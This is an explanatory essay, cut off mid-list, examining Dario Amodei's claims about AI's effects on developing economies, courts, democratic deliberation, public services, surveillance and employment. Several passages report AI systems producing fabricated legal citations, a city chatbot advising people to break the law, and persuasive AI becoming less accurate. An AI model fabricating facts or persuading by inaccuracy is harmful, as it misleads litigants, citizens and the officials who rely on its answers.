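Poor countries have usually caught up with rich ones by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Suppose a shirt needs $5 of cloth and half an hour of sewing. The sewing costs $10 in a rich country and 50 cents in a poor one, so even with $1 for shipping, a shirt imported into the rich country costs $6.50 and one made there costs $15. If a robot can sew the shirt for 40 cents anywhere, the local shirt costs $5.40 and the imported one $6.40. The poor country then loses the factory, the jobs, the foreign investment and the chance to learn harder trades.

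Patel challenged Amodei by arguing that catch-up growth happens because poor countries have underused workers whom foreign capital and know-how can put to work, and that this stops working once labour is no longer scarce. Amodei had conceded in his essay that automation is a particular problem for countries that have not yet industrialised, and left it to economists and policymakers to solve.

Some economists think it was already getting harder for poor countries to grow through manufacturing. Dani Rodrik of Harvard showed in 2016 that factory employment now peaks at much lower incomes than it did in the first industrial countries. In 2020, Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled how robots could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In their model, firms in rich countries gain most from robots because their workers cost more, so investors move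 money from poor countries to rich ones. The goods that poor countries make with unskilled labour also become cheaper relative to the goods they import.

Poor countries can also grow through office work, but AI has already begun to automate some of it, while people still do most sewing. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. In South Asia, AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

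The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones, because more people in poorer countries farm, build or trade by hand. That protects workers now but also limits the gains from AI. At current rates of adoption, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in poorer ones, and attributes about two thirds of the difference to wider use of AI in advanced economies. Governments can narrow that part of the gap by expanding electricity, internet access and training.

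Poor countries might be able to supply the AI industry instead of sewing shirts. Low- and middle-income countries account for at least a third of world exports of the goods used to build AI systems. But the largest exporters in this group are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which all already have large electronics industries.

Amodei told Patel that philanthropy should play a part, but that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested building data centres in Africa and making sure that some of the new AI-driven drug companies start in the developing world, with local people founding them and supervising the AI. Data centres would bring investment, but they employ few people once built, and they would compete for electricity in places where many schools have no electricity. Drug companies would create better jobs for a small number of graduates. Amodei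 was also describing a transition in which companies still need people to run them. If companies stop needing people, countries that own little of the AI could no longer sell cheap labour or supervision, and would depend on what its owners chose to share.

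## Whether AI can strengthen democracy, courts and individual rights

Whether the owners of AI share its benefits is partly a political question. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no such tendency towards democracy or peace. In politics, unlike in medicine, both sides can use the technology, so a secret police force can have the same AI as the people it watches. He also recalls that American officials once expected free trade to make China more liberal, and that many people expected the same of the internet.

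In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei raises another worry, that AI could remove a limit on dictators. Today they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to be cruel. AI could also search billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping advanced chips from rivals. The coalition would use this lead to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the nationalism in Amodei's view of China as an existential threat.

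Within countries, he hopes AI could make courts fairer, help citizens agree, deliver public services and support dissidents.

### Fairer judgements

Laws often rely on vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", because no formula can cover every case. People have to interpret these phrases, and their biases affect how they do it. Amodei thinks AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He thinks it could at least help judges decide, but does not want it to replace them.

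Human judges are inconsistent. In a 2006 German experiment, judges and prosecutors rolled dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice, and those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, compared with five months for those who rolled a low one.

Consistent sentencing can still be unfair. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 12 months, and half of all judges give 9 while the other half give 15. The average is right, but each defendant's sentence depends on which judge they happen to get. An AI that always gives 13 months would remove that element of chance, but every defendant would serve a month too long.

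In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and much less to precedent. GPT-4o, like law students tested earlier, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. It continued to do so even when the researchers told it to take sympathy into account.

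Posner has since run another test, in which human judges and AI models decided which country's or state's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges disagreed with one another and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

These results support Amodei if sympathy is a bias. Posner suspects it is often part of good judging, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. The experiments can't show which view is right, because they measure what influences a decision, not whether it is just. They also mostly test how AI applies rules, while Amodei's claim is about vague standards.

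Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, come closer to testing that claim. They asked 26 language models and a group of people to make 25 judgements about what is reasonable, a standard courts routinely use. The models' answers generally matched people's, though matching people can also mean copying their prejudices.

Models also have biases. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested models from six families on 550 sentences, each written in 27 versions that differed only in gender and pronouns. The models' judgements of what was fair changed between versions. In the most extreme case, the best model was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when it used a singular non-binary pronoun. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models favour sympathetic victims or prestigious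 people, and found them modestly fairer than humans. But the results differed between models and even between runs of one model.

Agreement between models does not show that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), researchers asked three leading models and three people to grade legal analyses of European human rights cases. On one measure of agreement, the models scored 0.41 out of a possible 1 and the people 0.09, but the models' grades correlated only weakly with the people's average. Because the people agreed so little, their grades are a poor standard too, and it is hard to say who graded better.

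### What courts have gained and lost so far

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani laws and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

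Judges who received the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. In a district with a typical share of them, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the faster decisions were no worse. The training steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

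Mehmood and colleagues tested a tool they had built themselves, but they registered their analysis in advance. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help reduce court delays, which are an injustice to people waiting for a ruling. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's hope of less biased courts, because the way the judges wrote about gender or religion changed little.

AI has also led people to cite many invented cases in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material fabricated by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held more than 2,000, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

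Nobody knows how many filings use AI without trouble, so the count does not give an error rate. Courts are probably also getting better at catching fakes. But the harm falls heavily on people AI was supposed to help. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a legal services company's finding that 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer.

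Software can catch a made-up case by looking it up, but other mistakes are harder to find. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client could have won, or relied on rulings that a higher court had set aside. Commercial legal databases flag such rulings, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case to notice a needless concession.

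Judges have made these mistakes too. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, signed an order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants who had not been sued, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). It also cited a non-existent appeal decision and made-up passages of the law, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Wingate's court said a law clerk had used AI, and called the errors clerical. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out his later injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge.

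### Someone to answer for the decision

The Mississippi case ended as it should because there was a judge to blame and another to take over. If every court in a country used the same model, a second judge would get advice from the same model as the first, and an appeal would be a much weaker check.

Posner sees other obstacles to AI judges. A model can write a persuasive opinion, but its stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. Judges also work within a system of appeals and political pressures that shapes their behavior. He accepts that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones too, but when a case could go either way, he wants a person to decide it, "so we can argue about it".

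This argument is about legitimacy, and better accuracy would not answer it. People who lose a case are asked to obey a decision they think is wrong. They have more reason to obey if they had a hearing before someone the public can criticise, and in some places vote out or impeach. AI advice could weaken that reason even if a person signs every ruling. Law professors Coan and Surden (2025) warn of the "seeming neutrality" of AI's legal analysis, and a tired judge with a long list of cases may not question it.

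Amodei's partial answer is that researchers could study how a judicial AI was trained and look inside it for hidden bias, which nobody can do with a human judge. That would be an advantage if the methods worked well enough, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as bias. Developers could remove a judicial AI's response to a defendant's suffering because they considered it a flaw, or add one because they considered it mercy, and their choice would affect every case in the country. A legislature should make that choice in public, because otherwise a company would make it by default.

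### Helping citizens agree

Amodei also hopes AI can find common ground between citizens. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion makes decisions legitimate. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results of experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain in *Science*.

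About five people at a time gave their opinions on a question of public policy. Then the system worked as follows:

1. One language model wrote possible group statements based on the opinions.
2. A second model predicted how much each person would like each statement, and the system picked the ones likely to win the most support.
3. The participants ranked these statements and criticised the winner.
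4. The system wrote revised statements that took the criticism into account, and the participants chose again.

The participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, and the mediators were other participants paid to write statements people would like, so the study does not show that AI is better than professional mediators. More interestingly, groups were less divided afterwards, while people who only exchanged opinions did not move closer together.

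The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that it met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike most real assemblies, it had no expert witnesses and no stage for establishing facts, which matters because a group can easily agree on something false.

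*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements overweighted minority views. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities, but the designers' choices affected what the group appeared to think, and most participants would have no way of noticing.

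Other critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas did not think discussion should be designed to produce consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may also be too vague to decide anything. If a town is split over whether to build a road, the statement "transport should serve everyone" will be popular but won't help the council decide.

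Governments have made more use of a simpler program called Polis, from the Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit that Amodei mentions. Users post short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. Taiwan used it in 2015 to find common ground on regulating Uber. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to suggest and vote on plans for its future, and Google's AI helped sort thousands of ideas. The participants agreed on a great many of them, but they had chosen to take part, and their votes weren't binding.

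AI can read thousands of opinions at once, but citizens still have to write them and come back to read the results. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this limit and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would miss the discussion that makes them change their minds.

### Getting people what they are owed

Many people never receive help they are entitled to. The American tax authority estimates that about one in five workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages, don't claim it. Amodei imagines an AI that would "give you everything you're legally entitled to" and help people follow confusing rules. He writes that poor public services are a major cause of cynicism about government.

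Governments have used software in this area for years, with very different results.

| System | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, 2020: software that estimated poverty from phone records and satellite images | Paying emergency cash during the pandemic | It wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than choosing by area would have |
| Britain: Caddy, an AI assistant for Citizens Advice staff | Answering questions about benefits, debt and housing | The government said a trial halved the time to get an answer |
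| New York City, from 2023: a chatbot for businesses | Explaining city rules | Reporters found it telling employers and landlords that they could break the law |
| Michigan, 2013 to 2015: an automated fraud detector | Finding false unemployment claims | It wrongly accused about 40,000 people |
| Australia, until 2019: "Robodebt" | Recovering overpaid benefits | The government unlawfully demanded over A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people |

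The Michigan and Australian systems used fairly crude rules, and a modern AI might have made far fewer mistakes. But the systems did so much damage because they were built to take money back, and people had to prove the computer wrong. In the Togo scheme, a mistake left someone without a payment, which was bad but did not put them in debt.

The systems closest to Amodei's idea are the ones that work for the claimant. Governments have a reason not to build them, because they would increase spending. If one in five eligible people does not claim a benefit, reaching everyone would raise the number of payments by a quarter. Charities or people's own AI assistants could help people claim instead, provided that agencies accept claims made this way. Current chatbots are good enough to help with many forms, but a wrong answer can leave a poor family unable to pay its rent, so someone has to be responsible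 for correcting mistakes.

### Dissidents with an AI adviser

Amodei is most hopeful about AI's effect on dictatorships if democracies control the best models, because they could then provide uncensored information and AI that dictators can't block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and writes about how to organise against dictators.

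His argument depends on common knowledge. People may all despise a ruler and still stay at home, because each thinks the others are loyal. Even if everyone in a town would protest if they expected a thousand others to come, nobody goes until they all learn at the same time that they are not alone, from something public such as a joke on a wall or a crowd in a square. A chatbot talks to each person privately, so it can give good advice without creating common knowledge. It would help more by making it safer for people to find each other.

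Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that China's censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

Access alone may not change much either. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the rest read blocked news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it, and their views of the government changed. So free information can undermine a dictatorship, as Amodei says, but someone has to make people want it. A persuasive AI might do that better than a website.

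Dictators can also keep such AI out. China blocks foreign chatbots and requires its own to follow official values, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. Iran cut off almost all internet access during protests in January 2026. A small model stored on a phone would still work offline, but it would be weaker than the state's AI, and the police could punish anyone who had it.

Recent research on persuasion supports both sides of the argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money. Earlier work by Hackenburg's team, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.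 That favours a government willing to lie. Such a government also controls which AI its citizens use every day, while a dissident's AI has to reach them in secret.

These experiments measured opinions and donations, usually after one conversation. Nobody has tested Amodei's worry that years of such conversations could make people loyal to a ruler they fear.

### The same tools watch citizens

Amodei suggests that AI could look for violations of basic rights by police and courts. Stanford researchers showed in 2017 that software can do part of this. They analysed body-camera recordings of 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones. A supervisor would struggle to review that much footage. But the study depended on the police, who owned the recordings, agreeing to share them. The police could also use the same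 software to find drivers who criticised them.

By 2026 Amodei ranked democratic governments second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of those who might misuse AI. The list also included AI companies. He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own people "entirely illegitimate", but American law may not prevent the surveillance. For example, he said that recording every conversation on public streets is probably constitutional. It used to be pointless because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out what each citizen thinks. He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, asking for great caution and safeguards.

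Within weeks Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government over these limits. The military was already using Anthropic's models on its classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons.

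On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms linked to foreign enemies. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

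The Pentagon had a serious argument that voters elect the government, not Amodei, and that a contractor able to veto military decisions has a power democracies normally keep from private firms. Anthropic could reply that any company may refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks is wrong, and that the government was free to buy elsewhere. The court stepped in because the government went much further than buying elsewhere.

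But Anthropic's refusal could protect citizens only while no other capable supplier agreed. A contractual limit also disappears when the company changes its policy or its owners. Amodei has said he would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, against these uses of AI. Such a law would bind every agency and supplier, and voters could change it. Congress would have to pass it while the executive branch, which would lose the power, argued that existing law was enough.

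## Work, income and meaning when AI does most jobs

If AI takes over most work, people will need an income and something worth doing, even if their government respects their rights. In his 2024 essay, Amodei treats these as separate questions and finds the income question harder.

### Would life still have meaning?

Amodei thinks people would be wrong to find a task meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He writes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them. He enjoys video games, swimming and cycling up mountains, although other people are much better at them and nobody pays him to do them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that anyone who wants a sense of achievement could still spend years on something difficult. In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei adds that people still devote their lives to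 chess and Go, and win admiration for it, even though machines play better.

But it may be easier to accept being second-best than being unnecessary. An average nurse isn't troubled by better nurses elsewhere, because her own patients still need her. Amodei also fits his swimming and games around running a company, so his hobbies don't show how he would feel with nothing else to do.

Research on people who lose their jobs is discouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet their library borrowing fell by about half, even after the library dropped its fee. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life, and on average their satisfaction did not fully recover even after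 they found new jobs.

Those people lost money as well as work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of the two in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh by giving some people a paid job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved mental wellbeing much more than the money alone did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay.

Retirement gives more reason for hope. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, though little else in their days changed. They probably felt less ashamed, because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If almost nobody worked, that shame might disappear for everyone. But few people in the refugee camps had jobs either, and work still helped those who got it, so shame can't fully explain the benefit.

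Giving people money seems to have smaller effects, both good and bad, than supporters and critics expect. In a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell in the first year, but this improvement had faded by the second. Because they could all still look for work, the trial is weak evidence about a world without jobs.

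In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a more extreme world, where technology has solved every practical problem and people no longer need to make an effort even outside work. Amodei might cycle uphill to get fit, but in Bostrom's world he could take a drug instead. Bostrom argues that people can still choose goals that count only if they reach them by their own effort, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other people can also supply such goals, for example when your sister wants you, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

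John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), would welcome the end of most jobs because he thinks modern work makes many people's lives worse. But he worries that machines would also take over science and the fight against disease, so that people would enjoy results they did nothing to achieve. He still defends a life of games and other freely chosen pursuits, much like the one Amodei describes. He takes the loss more seriously than Amodei, who expects AI to make the great discoveries but says little about what people would lose as a result.

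Games also raise the question of who chooses them. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei, while at OpenAI, suggested in passing in an internal chat that immersive video games could help prevent unrest among people who had lost their jobs to AI. In January 2026 Amodei warned that people could become addicted to AI, or let it direct everything they do and lose any pride in their achievements.

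### Why a worse worker can still earn a wage

Amodei expects that at first AI will do part of each job and people will do the rest. If AI does 90% of an accountant's work, she can spend all her time on the other 10% and serve ten times as many clients. Amodei thinks the remaining tasks will expand until they employ almost everyone. For all accountants to keep their jobs, clients would have to want ten times as much accounting. If they wanted only three times as much, seven in ten accountants would have to find other work.

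Amodei argues that people could keep earning for a while even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that a less productive party can still gain by doing the work in which its disadvantage is smallest.

| | Designs per hour | Forms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI on one chip | 100 | 20 |
| One worker | 1 | 10 |

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or check 20 forms in an hour of chip time. A worker is slower at both and checks only 10 forms an hour. Customers pay $1 for a design, and there are too few chips to make all the designs they want. Using a chip to check forms would therefore cost its owner $5 in lost design sales for each form. The owner makes more money by hiring the worker at slightly less than $5 a form, which pays her almost $50 an hour.

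The most she can earn is

highest wage = price of an hour of chip time × (worker's forms per hour ÷ chip's forms per hour)

Here that is half the price of an hour of chip time, so her wage falls as companies build more chips and the price drops.

| Price of an hour of chip time | Cost of a form checked by AI | Worker's highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $50 |
| $10 | 50 cents | $5 |
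| $1 | 5 cents | 50 cents |

Designs get cheaper too. When an hour of chip time costs $10, competition should push the price of a design down to about 10 cents, so a wage of $5 still buys 50 designs. But if rents stay the same, she can afford only a tenth as much housing. Cheap AI therefore makes her poorer only to the extent that she needs things AI can't make cheaper, such as land.

Better AI also lowers the worker's wage. An hour of her time currently saves half an hour of chip time. If the AI became a thousand times faster at checking forms, her hour would save only 1.8 seconds, and explaining the job to her could take longer. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that once AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with them could make them not worth hiring.

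The cap doesn't apply where customers insist on a human, because more computing power can't replace one there. Amodei is less sure about this kind of work but doubts there is enough of it for nearly everyone. He says his sister found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her during a difficult pregnancy.

### Economists on when wages fall

The economist and blogger Noah Smith made the best-known case that people will still have jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which Amodei's essay links to. He argues that computing power will always be limited and that people will keep finding valuable uses for it, so some work will always be left to people because the chips are more useful elsewhere. He thinks pay could even be higher than today. He accepts that AI might compete with people for energy, and suggests governments could limit AI's energy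 use.

Matthew Barnett replied in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI that comparative advantage guarantees people some gain from trading with AI, but doesn't guarantee them enough to live on. If companies can add AI workers much faster than land, factories and raw materials, each extra worker, human or AI, adds less output, and human pay could fall below the cost of food. Barnett and Smith both accept comparative advantage but disagree about how scarce chips will be compared with everything else.

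In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which computers take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks that computers can't yet do. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages rise at first, then collapse as computers approach that limit. Wages can fall even earlier if automation displaces workers faster than firms invest in the machines and buildings needed to employ them productively elsewhere.

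Pascual Restrepo of Yale looks at the end of that process in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers take over all the work that growth depends on, including the weak links that raise people's pay in other models. People may keep some of the other work, and their pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, as in the example above. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing with the number of chips.

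In 2024 Amodei expected the first stage to last "a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. He thought the economy would then need a new design, perhaps with a large basic income or a system in which AIs hand out resources according to human values.

### From reassurance to warning

In 2025, Amodei's public emphasis shifted toward job losses. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. In a television interview that November, he said AI would first help junior staff in fields such as finance and consulting and then replace them, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

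In his January 2026 essay, Amodei accepted that workers have always adapted to new machines, as farmers did when they moved to factories, but he would "bet pretty strongly against" the same happening with AI. One reason is speed, since AI took over nearly all of some engineers' coding within two years. Another is that AI affects many kinds of work at once. A graduate who couldn't find work in finance could once have tried law or consulting, but AI is improving at all three and will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear.

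He also expects AI to overtake less able workers first, and retraining can't easily change ability. But a 2023 study of customer service agents, which his 2024 essay links to, found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of the least experienced and least skilled agents by about a third and barely helped the best. His prediction could still be right, because an assistant that helps weaker workers catch up may replace them once it can do the whole job.

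In 2024, Amodei argued that people would thrive by doing the 10% of a job that AI could not do. He now says that AI companies find those gaps and train the next model to fill them, often within months, which undermines that argument. He also used to expect people to keep their advantage in physical work for a significant time, but now thinks AI-designed robots might shorten that time.

### What has happened to jobs so far

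The predicted unemployment has not arrived. The economist Luis Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, puts the American rate at 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). But Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030, and in January he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

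The strongest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 11% since ChatGPT's release, while in less exposed occupations it had risen by 10%. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

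That is the group Amodei warned about, but the loss is much smaller than half of all jobs, and AI may not be the cause. Critics blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia.

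Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs AI can help with, so a study that looks only at AI may mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, remote work still predicted a fall in junior hiring, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers at the New York Federal Reserve, cited in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, suggest that remote work reduces junior hiring because new graduates are harder to train from a distance.

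Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* supports its case by noting that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. A separate study by Joshua Mask of Temple University (2026) found lower pay among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

Remote work less easily explains why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, long after offices had changed. It could explain some of the widening, because people spend four years in the 22-to-25 age group, so a drop in hiring in 2022 would take about that long to show up fully. If the gap keeps growing in 2027 while remote work stays steady, AI will be the better explanation.

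Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reported in 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed jobs, despite a slowdown in junior hiring. But unemployment figures may not show the full effect of that slowdown, because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed.

### Three scenarios from his own company

In September 2026 Anthropic published a model of the American economy up to 2030, by Korinek and others. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers change the model's assumptions about AI. The model has three scenarios, without probabilities for any of them. The unemployment and income figures below come from The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026), and the output figures come from Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*.

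| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment among white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of output (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario resembles Amodei's warning, according to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. In that scenario, overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, knowledge workers' wages fall by 11.5% and other workers' wages rise by 33.6%. These wage changes fit Amodei's 2024 view that people would keep an advantage in physical work, but the model leaves out advances in robotics that could automate such work, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap*.

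In that scenario, workers as a group gain nothing from a much larger economy. They receive 45.2% of $44.4 trillion, or about $20.1 trillion. Without AI, they would receive about the same amount, 60% of the $33.6 trillion charted in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). The extra $11 trillion or so all goes to the owners of capital.

### Paying people who can no longer earn

In January Amodei proposed better data on job losses and higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies. He also asked companies to use AI to do more with the same staff, and suggested that rich companies might one day pay employees who no longer add economic value. In June he added incentives for employers to avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, which would pay them the difference between their old and new pay.

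Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a framework alongside the June essay that ties the policy response to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants and letting more people hold shares in AI companies through existing savings accounts, which can currently hold only index funds. At 10%, it recommends expanding unemployment benefits and encouraging firms to replace workers gradually. If unemployment rises beyond anything seen before, it suggests new taxes to fund a basic income or a public investment fund that shares its returns. The company also promised $350 million for research and fellowships.

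Wage insurance and retraining only help while there are other jobs to move to, so they belong to Amodei's first stage. In the second, people would need income from taxes or from owning part of the AI economy. A basic income of $12,000 a year for 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of what capital owners earn now, but only 13% of what they would earn in Anthropic's extreme scenario, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The plan is therefore affordable if AI brings enormous growth, but it would need much higher tax rates if AI took many jobs and added little to output.

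Congress is considering smaller steps. According to CBS News, one bill would tax AI companies on how much text their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Another would extend unemployment benefits to one year if unemployment reaches 8.5%.

Anthropic has said it would help pay for its proposals, but it also has a financial interest in the changes those proposals are meant to soften. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers. The figure doesn't prove Anthropic expects to replace them all, since employers also pay for tools that make their staff more productive.

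Amodei also worries that ordinary people could lose their political influence if the economy no longer needs them, since he writes that democracy ultimately rests on that need. John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of American output, and Amodei says Elon Musk's is already larger by that measure. People who live on a basic income would depend on politicians to keep paying it, and they could no longer apply pressure by going on strike. That is a good reason to give them shares in AI companies while employers still need them, because a government would find it harder to take away property than to cut a benefit.

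## How the benefits are used to justify building risky systems

Amodei thinks the technology that could cure most diseases could also cause a catastrophe, and his company builds some of the most capable versions of it. The hoped-for benefits are part of his defence. He has made the case in pieces, in essays published between October 2024 and November 2026. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits, and people would lose them if nobody built it.
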